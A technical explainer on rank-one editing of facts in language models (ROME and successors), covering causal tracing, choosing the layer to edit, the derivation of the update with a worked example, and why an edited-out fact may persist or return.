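# Rank-one editing of facts in language models: how it works, why the old fact can return, and how to test for removal

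## What a factual edit changes, and three ways the model can undo it

Rank-one model editing changes a single fact in a trained language model by making a small, calculated correction to one of its weight matrices. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. Retraining a model to correct one fact is slow and can disrupt much else the model has learned. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which computes the correction directly and takes about two seconds per fact on a single graphics processor. The paper offered ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and others have since turned it and its successors into practical editors.

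The running example moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. Before the edit, a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The edit is meant to change the completion to "Paris", for this prompt and its paraphrases, without changing the model's answers about other landmarks. ROME usually achieves this. But the new answer does not show what happened to the association with Seattle inside the model. Most of the evidence on this comes from open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so it may not apply to the largest systems.

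Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. The triple has a direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

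### From the prompt to the answer

The models in question are transformers, and a transformer begins by splitting the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 48 of them. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and a feed-forward or MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), and each part adds its output to the vector it received. For the token at position *i*, layer *l* computes

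$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where *h* is the running vector, *a* the attention output and *m* the MLP output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, so an edit at one layer changes one term of a long sum. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

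The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that operate in parallel, each copying information from one token position to another. In the GPT family, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP part transforms the vector at each token and adds the result at that same token, without moving information between positions.

How these parts combine to produce "Seattle" is the subject of work by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who blocked or zeroed out pieces of the computation in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and watched what happened to the prediction. They describe three steps:

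1. At the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle", the early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream.
2. Information about the relation ("is located in the city of") reaches the last token of the prompt, "of".
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's position and add it at "of".

The model then converts the final vector at "of" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and "Seattle" gets the highest probability.

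In this prompt the subject comes before the relation, and the computation at each token can't use later tokens. The computation at "Needle" is therefore the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's city, its height or its architect. The MLP layers at that position supply several of the tower's attributes, including its city, so an edit there has to change the city while leaving the other attributes usable.

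### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

The edit goes into an MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL such a layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The up-projection expands the incoming vector, typically to four times its length; the nonlinear function acts on each entry of the result; and the down-projection brings it back to the width of the residual stream. (Llama and Qwen models add a third matrix that gates the expanded vector, but the down-projection has the same job.) Leaving out some constants, and writing *x* for the normalised input at one token, the computation is

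$$k = \sigma(W_{up}\,x), \qquad m = W_{down}\,k.$$

ROME treats the expanded vector *k* as a key and the output *m* as its value. The key identifies what the token stands for, here the Space Needle, and the down-projection returns the value the layer stores under that key. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention layers.

The comparison with a memory is older than ROME. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) made the first detailed case for it, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. The paper treats each neuron in a feed-forward layer as a memory cell. The cell's key is a row of weights in the first matrix, which responds to some pattern in the text. Its value is a row in the second matrix, which raises or lowers the scores of particular next tokens. Human annotators read the passages that most strongly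 activated each of 160 sampled keys and found a recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or text ending in a range of times. But a typical input activated hundreds of cells per layer, and the layer's top prediction usually differed from that of any single cell.

That last finding makes it awkward to look for a fact in one neuron. Meng and colleagues instead take the whole pattern of activation as the key, and view the down-projection as what engineers call a linear associative memory. The principle shows up in a tiny case. Take two keys of length one at right angles to each other, $k_1$ and $k_2$, and build the matrix

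$$W = v_1 k_1^{\top} + v_2 k_2^{\top}.$$

Multiplying *W* by $k_1$ gives exactly $v_1$, because the second term is zero, and multiplying it by $k_2$ gives $v_2$. The matrix stores both associations in the same weights. Keys in real models are not at right angles, so a lookup for one subject also returns part of what is stored for others, and adding a new association can change old ones.

Writing the Space Needle's new location into this store then takes a key, a value and a change to the matrix. For the key, ROME runs the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the expanded vectors at the last subject token. For the value, it searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris". The change itself is a rank-one update, the product of one column vector *u* and one row vector $w^{\top}$, with a formula that makes the matrix return the new value for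 the chosen key and disturbs the other associations as little as possible. For any incoming key *k*, the update adds

$$(u w^{\top})k = u\,(w^{\top} k)$$

to the layer's output. The row vector measures how well the incoming key matches, and the column vector supplies the correction, scaled by that match. When the text is about something else the match should be close to zero.

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues make this change at layer 18. They chose that layer using causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then tests which internal states bring back the right answer when restored. When the edited model processes the Space Needle prompt, the layers below 18 run as before, but the MLP at layer 18 produces a different output at the end of "Needle". The later layers receive this altered vector, attention heads carry part of it to "of", and "Paris" becomes more likely than "Seattle". The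 edit changes one of the model's 96 MLP matrices and none of its attention weights.

### Changing an answer and removing knowledge

The aim of an edit may be to make the model give a different answer or to remove the old answer from the model.

To change the answer, an edit has to make "Paris" more probable than "Seattle" when the prompt asks where the Space Needle is. This should hold across rewordings without affecting neighbouring subjects. These requirements concern only the output, so a large enough correction at one point in the sum will meet them, even if every other component contributes to "Seattle" just as it did before.

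Removal is a much stricter standard. It means that no practical method can recover the old object from the model, whether by rewording the prompt, adding context, inspecting the internal vectors, or making a small change to the weights that carries no information about the fact. An editor would have to deal with every route by which the network can arrive at "Seattle", including routes that are inactive when the prompt is a plain question. Two qualifications keep this standard from being impossible to meet. First, if the edited model answers "Seattle" after someone trains it on sentences placing the Space Needle there, it may only have relearned the fact, so the result does not show that the fact was still present. Second, some facts follow from others, so a model that links the tower to the 1962 World's Fair, and the fair to Seattle, can reach the old answer even if no trace of the direct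 association remains.

Suppression lies between the two, in that the old object stays recoverable but the edit keeps it out of the output. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT, its extension to many facts, suppress facts in this way. On its account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, later attention layers attend to it disproportionately, and the original fact doesn't appear in the output although the network still encodes it. The evidence covers only these two methods and three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. In one narrow sense the old fact is recoverable by construction, because a rank-one edit is added to the weights and anyone who kept a record of it can subtract it. The dispute is over how much an outsider can recover from the edited weights alone.

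Which aim matters depends on the purpose of the edit. If a country has elected a new president, changing the answer is enough, and erasing the predecessor would be a mistake because that person is still part of the answer to other questions. If the fact is someone's home address, suppressing it gives weak protection, particularly in a model whose weights are public.

### Three situations that go under "compensation"

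When an old answer returns after an edit, the model can be said to have compensated, but this description covers at least three situations with different causes. "The compensation problem" is a convenient name for them, not an established one. The research literature treats them separately, under terms such as self-repair or the retention of edits. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses "compensated" in a nearly opposite sense, for a deliberate correction in which the editor adjusts the output weights of other units so that a newly installed association does not appear in contexts where it does not belong.

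**The weights stay fixed after the edit.** Some prompts still produce "Seattle" because components outside the edit supply the old answer during a single forward pass (one run of the model from prompt to prediction). Several components could be responsible. The layers below the edited one have already added their information about the subject. Geva and colleagues (2023) report that the attention heads that extract the answer often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that respond mainly to the relation and promote a range of fitting answers (cities, in this example) largely regardless of the subject. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) find that a second set of layers can also compute the answer for most of the facts they examined.

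After the edit, the model's weights stay fixed, and it carries no memory of the edit from one prompt to the next. Only the activations, the temporary vectors that the model computes afresh for each input, differ between prompts. That difference can be enough to bring the old fact back, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the rest of the network puts "Seattle" 5 points ahead of "Paris" in the final scores, and that the edit adds 8 points to "Paris". Then "Paris" leads by 3, which softmax converts into odds of about 20 to 1. In a context where the subject's key matches the stored one only half as well, the edit adds only 4 points. The rest of the network still puts "Seattle" 5 points ahead, so "Seattle" now leads by 1, with odds of nearly 3 to 1.

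In real networks, later layers take the altered residual stream as input, so their outputs change too. When an experimenter disables a component, these changed outputs sometimes partly compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The later layers still compute the same functions during self-repair, but on different inputs. Experiments on self-repair provide only indirect evidence about edits, because an edit replaces the old signal with a new one instead of disabling a component.

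**Training continues after the edit.** A developer may edit a model and later fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, perhaps to make it follow instructions or to adapt it to medical documents. Fine-tuning changes the weights to predict the new texts better. Unless those texts concern the Space Needle, training rewards neither keeping the edit nor undoing it, so any damage to the edit is a side effect. Training may alter the edited matrix itself. It may also alter earlier layers, so that "Space Needle" no longer produces the key for which the update was computed, or later layers, so that the same value no longer leads to "Paris".

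As its title indicates, *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) studies whether edits survive fine-tuning. Tests need to measure separately whether the edited model loses "Paris" and whether it regains "Seattle", because a model that answers "London" after fine-tuning has lost "Paris" without regaining "Seattle".

**Someone copies the edit into another model.** An edit is a matrix, so someone can compute it for one model and add it to the corresponding matrix of another if the shapes match. Developers already transfer larger updates this way. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) takes the difference between the weights of a Llama model before and after fine-tuning, adds it to a neighbouring Llama version, and obtains a model that follows instructions well. Because that result involves two closely related models and the whole fine-tuning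 update, it is little evidence about whether a correction that depends on one key at one layer would also transfer.

A rank-one update's row vector is computed to fit the key that "Space Needle" produces in one particular model. The same subject generally produces a different key in another model. If the two models were trained separately, even the order of their neurons is arbitrary, so the vector's entries line up with unrelated neurons. An edit copied from one to the other may then do nothing for the Space Needle but change the output for some unrelated subject. The match should be better between a base model and its own fine-tuned version, but the result may still differ from editing first and fine-tuning afterwards, because the fine-tuning ran without the edit in place. The term "compensation" fits this case least well, because if the second model still answers "Seattle", the edit never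 matched its weights and there was no working edit to undo.

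## Choosing the layer and token to edit

To compute an edit, ROME needs a layer whose down-projection it will change and a token at which it will read the key. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and the Space Needle prompt has about ten tokens, so there are several hundred candidate pairs. Meng and colleagues narrowed them down with causal tracing, which pointed to the middle layers at the last subject token. Edits there do work well, but tracing is almost useless for predicting which layer is best to edit for an individual fact.

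### How causal tracing works

The method compares three runs of the same model on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the ordinary prompt. The experimenter saves every internal vector and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the token vectors of "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can still read "is located in the city of", but it has lost much of the information about which building the sentence describes, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
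3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the running vector with its saved clean version. The later layers then compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ for its probability when the experimenter restores the vector *h*. The total effect and the indirect effect are

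$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect is the part of that loss recovered by restoring one clean vector. For a Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922.

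Causal tracing works only if the noise is strong enough to damage the prediction and the model answers correctly without it. Meng and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. With noise a third as strong, the total effect nearly vanished. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which traces facts that change over time, keeps only the 533 records that its model answers correctly, because restoring a vector cannot recover an answer the model never gave.

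### What the traces showed in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors in late layers at the last prompt token also had large effects, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from that position.

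The vector at layer 15 is a running sum, so its effect doesn't show which component supplied the information. The experimenters therefore restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. The 6.6 figure comes from restoring a block of ten layers centred on layer 17, so it isn't evidence for a single site, although people often cite it that way.

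A further experiment restored the running vector while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. The low-layer vectors apparently have to pass through the middle MLP layers before they can help produce the answer. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not cause this change.

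The pattern also appeared in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the peak layer differed between models. Individual facts don't always follow it. "Windows" was the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", and recalling that "Mitsubishi Electric" has its headquarters in Tokyo didn't depend on the word "Electric". An edit keyed to the last token of such a name may target the wrong place.

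### From traces to a theory of storage

Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these results that facts are localised in the MLP modules of the middle layers, at the point when the model processes the subject's last token. They called this the localised factual association hypothesis. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an editor doesn't have to find the particular layer that stores the fact about Seattle.

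*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested the hypothesis by running ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token. Edits at earlier or later tokens either failed to carry over to reworded prompts or also changed the model's answers about other subjects. Edits generalised best to reworded prompts at layer 18, which is within the range of layers that causal tracing had identified.

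Tracing effects and editing performance are both high in the middle layers when averaged over many facts. These averages could agree even if, for any given fact, editing the layer with the strongest tracing effect worked no better than editing the layers next to it.

### Do traces predict which edits succeed?

Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their tracing effect is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery; they restored five MLP layers at a time and took the largest value over all tokens. They measured the edit by a rewrite score, the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

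$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer should also have higher edit scores there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits the model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

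The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the gap between the last layer and the others, since ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Editing the last layer works less well because no later attention layer can carry what it writes at "Needle" to "of", where the model makes its prediction. With nearly perfect scores elsewhere, tracing also had little variation left to explain. But the result held for reworded prompts, where there was more left to explain. Layer choice explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores on those prompts, and adding tracing raised that to 30.3%.

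Tracing concerns the true fact, so inserting a false one may be the wrong task. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five versions of the editing problem, each with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and constrained fine-tuning of five layers.

| Editing problem | Aim, in the Space Needle example | Variation explained by layer (ROME) | Most that tracing added (any method) |
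|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Paris" likely | 94.7% | 0.2% |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" unlikely | 85.7% | 0.3% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more likely | 88.0% | 1.1% |
| Fact forcing | Make "Seattle" likely although noise hides the subject | 42.2% | 3.2% |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, but even there it added only 3.2%. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing and has little practical use. The conclusion also held with another model (GPT-2 XL), another dataset (zsRE) and another localisation method (setting activations to zero instead of restoring them). It held, too, for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where a link between storage and editing should have been easiest to see.

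In the erasure experiment, an edit counted as a success if it made "Seattle" less likely on the prompt, which shows only suppression. Nobody tried to recover the old object afterwards, so the edit's location might still matter for removal.

### Why a good place to write need not hold the fact

Many facts in GPT-J have their strongest traces at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME rewrites them at layer 6. To write a new answer at a given layer, an edit needs an MLP input that identifies the subject well enough to give a distinctive key, and later layers that can carry the MLP's output to the end of the prompt. The layer need not have contributed to the old answer, because the vector that ROME writes can outweigh other layers' contributions to that answer or change what later layers contribute. Having more than one set of layers that can compute the answer would widen the mismatch between where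 traces are strongest and where edits work.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation close to the conjecture about middle layers, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They find this puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Both papers cite the same experiments on BERT, an older transformer, by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021). Meng and colleagues cite them for the claim that layers can be swapped with little effect, and Hase and colleagues for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both claims can be true if only some swaps are harmless, but then researchers have to measure the range of interchangeable layers in each model.

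A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025) make this point more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case in which edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

Edits may still help researchers find some of the components involved. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and identified the internal features that the edits switched on or off. For 24 edits, they then manipulated these features in the unedited model. The top 5% of features that had switched on raised the new object's score by 9.98 points, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen only by their influence on the answer. The edits added little information about what had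 produced the old object. The two selections lowered its score by similar amounts, 42.4 and 41.3 points, and ranking by influence did better once a filter had removed small changes.

### How researchers choose layers now

Causal tracing is still a common starting point, even for new kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked words, and finds that the effect peaks at the same site in all four models it compares. Other methods choose a layer separately for each fact. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the input and edits it together with its two neighbours.

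Choosing the layers separately for each fact may not help much. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to choose layers on Gemma3. Edits succeeded 94.77% of the time in the last three layers, 95.22% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.00% in layers chosen for each input, but choosing for each input scored about two points lower on generality than the other two methods.

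Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used R-ROME, a revised version of ROME, to edit each test fact at every layer. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer. For GPT-2 XL on zsRE, accuracy on the edited prompt was 1.0000 with the best layer for each fact and 0.9993 with the golden layer. The gap was usually small, though it was statistically insignificant in only 5 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The main exception was WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where Gemma3-12B scored 0.930 with the best layer for each fact and 0.854 with the golden layer.

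Trying every layer is slow, so they also propose a shortcut, Layer Gradient Analysis. It uses gradients, which describe how the model's loss on a given answer changes as the weights of a layer change. For each query $Q_i$ in a small sample, the method computes one gradient for the old answer $K_i$ and another for the new answer $K_i'$, and scores layer *L* by their inner product:

$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i').$$

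The method excludes layers with outlying scores, then selects the remaining layer with the highest score for editing. It needs no trial edits, and on GPT-2 XL the calculation ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

Datta and colleagues justify the score with a bound. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the new answer's loss by *δ* has length $\delta/\lVert g'\rVert$, where *g′* is the gradient for the new answer. A large inner product guarantees that *g′* isn't small relative to the old answer's gradient, and so limits the size of the edit. But by this argument the length of *g′* alone would be a better score, because it gives the size of the smallest change exactly. In their comparison on WikiBio, that score did just as well in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B but much worse in GPT-2 XL (0.494 against 0.733 overall). The reason to include the old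 answer is therefore mainly empirical, and in this comparison only the GPT-2 XL result supports it.

The table below lists the overall scores on zsRE. Each score averages success on the prompt, rewordings, related questions and unrelated facts. The random column is the mean of three layers.

| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Layer gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
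| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Tracing beats a random choice in all three models. This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because here tracing picks one layer for a whole dataset and doesn't have to distinguish between facts. The gradient method improves on tracing by an average of only 1.94% across datasets and editing methods on GPT-2 XL. On Gemma3-12B, it raised accuracy on the edited prompt from 0.858 to 0.954, but the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 0.942 to 0.774. On WikiRecent, a dataset of recent facts, an older gradient method called SaLEM did slightly better on GPT-2 XL.

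### Choosing a site in an unfamiliar model

The best layer to edit in one model may not be the best in another. The best fixed layers for accuracy on the edited prompt were between 15 and 19 in GPT-2 XL on all five datasets, but between 4 and 19 in LLaMA2-7B. Models can also differ in how much they rely on MLP and attention layers to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLP layers badly damages recall in GPT and LLaMA models, but that blocking early attention layers also does substantial damage in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. An MLP edit may still work in such a model, but more of the old answer may come through weights that ROME doesn't change.

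For a model nobody has edited before, the evidence supports a search along these lines:

1. Collect about 100 facts of the kind to be edited, all of which the model answers correctly, and keep others back for a final check. The sample should resemble the real edits. Choosing the layer on a different dataset usually cost little, but LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on WikiBio fell from 0.984 to 0.840 when the layer came from CounterFact.
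2. Start with the last subject token. Trace some of the facts, especially those with long names, to see whether an earlier token matters more.
3. Try every layer if the model is small enough, restoring the original weights after each edit. Hase and colleagues needed about eight hours on one graphics processor to test 652 facts at eight layers of GPT-J. At that rate, 100 facts at all 28 layers would take a little over four hours. For a larger model, use averaged traces or gradients to draw up a shortlist, and test the layers on it.
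4. Score rewordings, neighbouring subjects and the subject's other properties as well as the edited prompt. These can favour different layers: in GPT-J, later layers generally preserved a subject's other properties better, while most of the other scores favoured earlier ones. A high score on unrelated facts means little by itself, because an edit that does nothing gets a perfect one. In GPT-2 XL the last layer scored best on that measure on every dataset.
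5. Fix one layer and confirm it on the facts kept back. Check whether the source of any layer number counts from 0, as Meng and colleagues do, or from 1, as Hase and colleagues do. If the aim is removal, also compare the leading candidates on how easily the old object can be recovered, since none of the scores above measures that.

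## Computing and inserting the rank-one update

After a layer and a token are chosen, ROME computes the key and the value for the new fact. To turn them into a change to the down-projection, it also needs a summary of the keys that ordinary text produces at that layer. Only the value requires optimisation, which adjusts a single vector while the model's weights stay fixed.

### The key

The key is an average over short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening that the model has generated. With $x_j$ for the openings, *s* for the subject and *k*(·) for the vector that enters the down-projection at the last subject token (6,400 entries long in GPT-2 XL), the formula is

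$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

Attention in the lower layers mixes earlier words into the vector at "Needle", so a key from one text would partly reflect that text. The main text of the ROME paper gives 50 openings of 2 to 10 tokens, and its implementation notes give 20, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10. The exact number seems to matter little, since Meng and colleagues found that using more or longer openings changed the overall editing score by at most 0.1, while leaving them out lowered it from 89.2 to 86.1.

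The texts stop at the subject, so the key contains nothing about the relation. Questions about the tower's height therefore retrieve the edited value too.

### The value

The value has to make the model answer "Paris" when asked for the city, and leave the tower otherwise recognisable. To find it, ROME overrides the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector *z*, lets the later layers run as usual, and adjusts *z* by gradient descent to reduce the loss

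$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o_* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[x \mid p'] \,\|\, P[x \mid p']\big).$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with *z* in place, *P* is its prediction without it, and *λ* is a fixed weight. The prompt *p* is "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and $o_*$ is "Paris". The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely after each random opening and the prompt.

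The second term uses another prompt, *p′*, of the form "Space Needle is a". The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. This term penalises any *z* that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Meng and colleagues call such a change essence drift, and the penalty does not always prevent it. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game "for years as a standard for Microsoft Office". The penalty covers only one prompt, so it does not directly protect facts such as the tower's height or architect.

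The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05. The second term is never negative, so at that loss the model gives "Paris" a geometric mean probability of at least 95% over the openings. The final *z* becomes the value $v_*$.

"Seattle" appears in neither term. Its probability falls as the new answer's rises, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. The search runs through the complete network, so it finds a vector strong enough to outweigh the other layers' contributions to "Seattle" on these prompts.

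### The summary of ordinary keys

To limit the damage to other subjects, ROME uses the matrix $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of *K* are the keys already in use. No list of these keys exists, so Meng and colleagues collected 100,000 key vectors by running the model on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, using every token in each article and not only names.

An entry on the diagonal of *C* is large if the corresponding neuron is often strongly active. An entry off the diagonal is large if its two neurons tend to be active together. An editor computes *C* once per layer and reuses it for every fact. Multiplying *C* by a constant leaves ROME's update unchanged.

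### Deriving the update

Write *W* for the down-projection before the edit and *V* for the values that belong to the keys in *K*. The derivation assumes that *W* already fits these pairs as well as any matrix can, in the sense of least squares. Such a matrix satisfies

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}.$$

The edited matrix *W′* should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while returning the new value exactly:

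$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k_* = v_*.$$

The standard method for such a problem introduces a vector of multipliers, Λ, one for each entry of the constraint, and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W'K - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(W'k_* - v_*).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *W′* to zero gives

$$W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}.$$

Subtracting the equation for *W* removes the unknown values *V* and leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Since *C* is symmetric, and assuming it has an inverse,

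$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

Putting this into the constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ and solving for Λ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the layer's desired output and its current output, and the denominator is a single number. The update is the product of the column vector Λ and the row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, so it has rank one.

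Pretraining trains all the layers together to predict text, so there is no reason to expect *W* to solve a least-squares problem exactly. The formula does not depend on that assumption, because minimising $\lVert (W' - W)K\rVert^2$, the total squared change in the layer's outputs on ordinary text, under the same constraint gives the same update. The edit therefore changes those outputs as little as the constraint allows, whether or not they were correct.

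For any other key *k*, the formulas combine into

$$W'k = Wk + \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The fraction is the match between *k* and the stored key, and it equals 1 for the stored key itself.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Let *W* be the 2×2 identity matrix, so the layer returns each key unchanged before the edit. Let *C* be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so ordinary text uses the first direction more strongly than the second. The edit should make the layer return $v_* = (3, 1)$ for the key $k_* = (1, 1)$.

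1. The current output is $Wk_* = (1, 1)$, so the gap is $(2, 0)$.
2. Dividing each entry of the key by the matching diagonal entry of *C* gives $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$.
3. The denominator is $0.25 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 1.25$.
4. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives $\Lambda = (1.6, 0)$.

The edited matrix is therefore

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

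Multiplying it by $(1, 1)$ gives $(1.4 + 1.6,\ 1) = (3, 1)$, as required.

The edit also changes the output for other keys. The output for the common key $(1, 0)$ changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.4, 0)$, a shift of 0.4, and the output for the rare key $(0, 1)$ changes from $(0, 1)$ to $(1.6, 1)$, a shift of 1.6. If *C* were the identity matrix, the same calculation would give $\Lambda = (1, 0)$, and both outputs would shift by 1.0.

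Using *C* moves most of the disturbance onto the direction that ordinary text uses less. If each squared shift is weighted by how strongly text uses the direction, the total is 4 × 0.16 + 1 × 2.56 = 3.2, compared with 4 + 1 = 5 for the identity matrix. The average disturbance is lower, but a rare key that lies along the less-used direction shifts more than it would without *C*. In a language model, this could happen to a little-known subject whose key resembles that of the Space Needle.

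### What the edit replaces

Given the stored key $k_*$, the edited layer outputs exactly $v_*$ instead of its old output $Wk_*$. The edit leaves the weights of every other layer unchanged.

The replacement is exact only for the averaged key $k_*$. In a real prompt, the vector at "Needle" differs somewhat from $k_*$, so the match is only close to 1, and later training can change it further. For ROME to work on reworded prompts without much effect on other subjects, this match must stay high while the match for other subjects stays low.

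### Measuring edits with CounterFact and zsRE

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to test both requirements. Each of its 21,919 records has a subject, a relation, the true object and a false object for the editor to write in. The false object usually starts out less likely than the true one, which makes the edit harder than correcting an answer the model was already unsure about. Each record also contains reworded prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects, which have the same true object as the edited subject. For the Eiffel Tower, the neighbours might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.

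CounterFact has three standard scores, all percentages:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more likely than the old object on the edited prompt.
- The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts.
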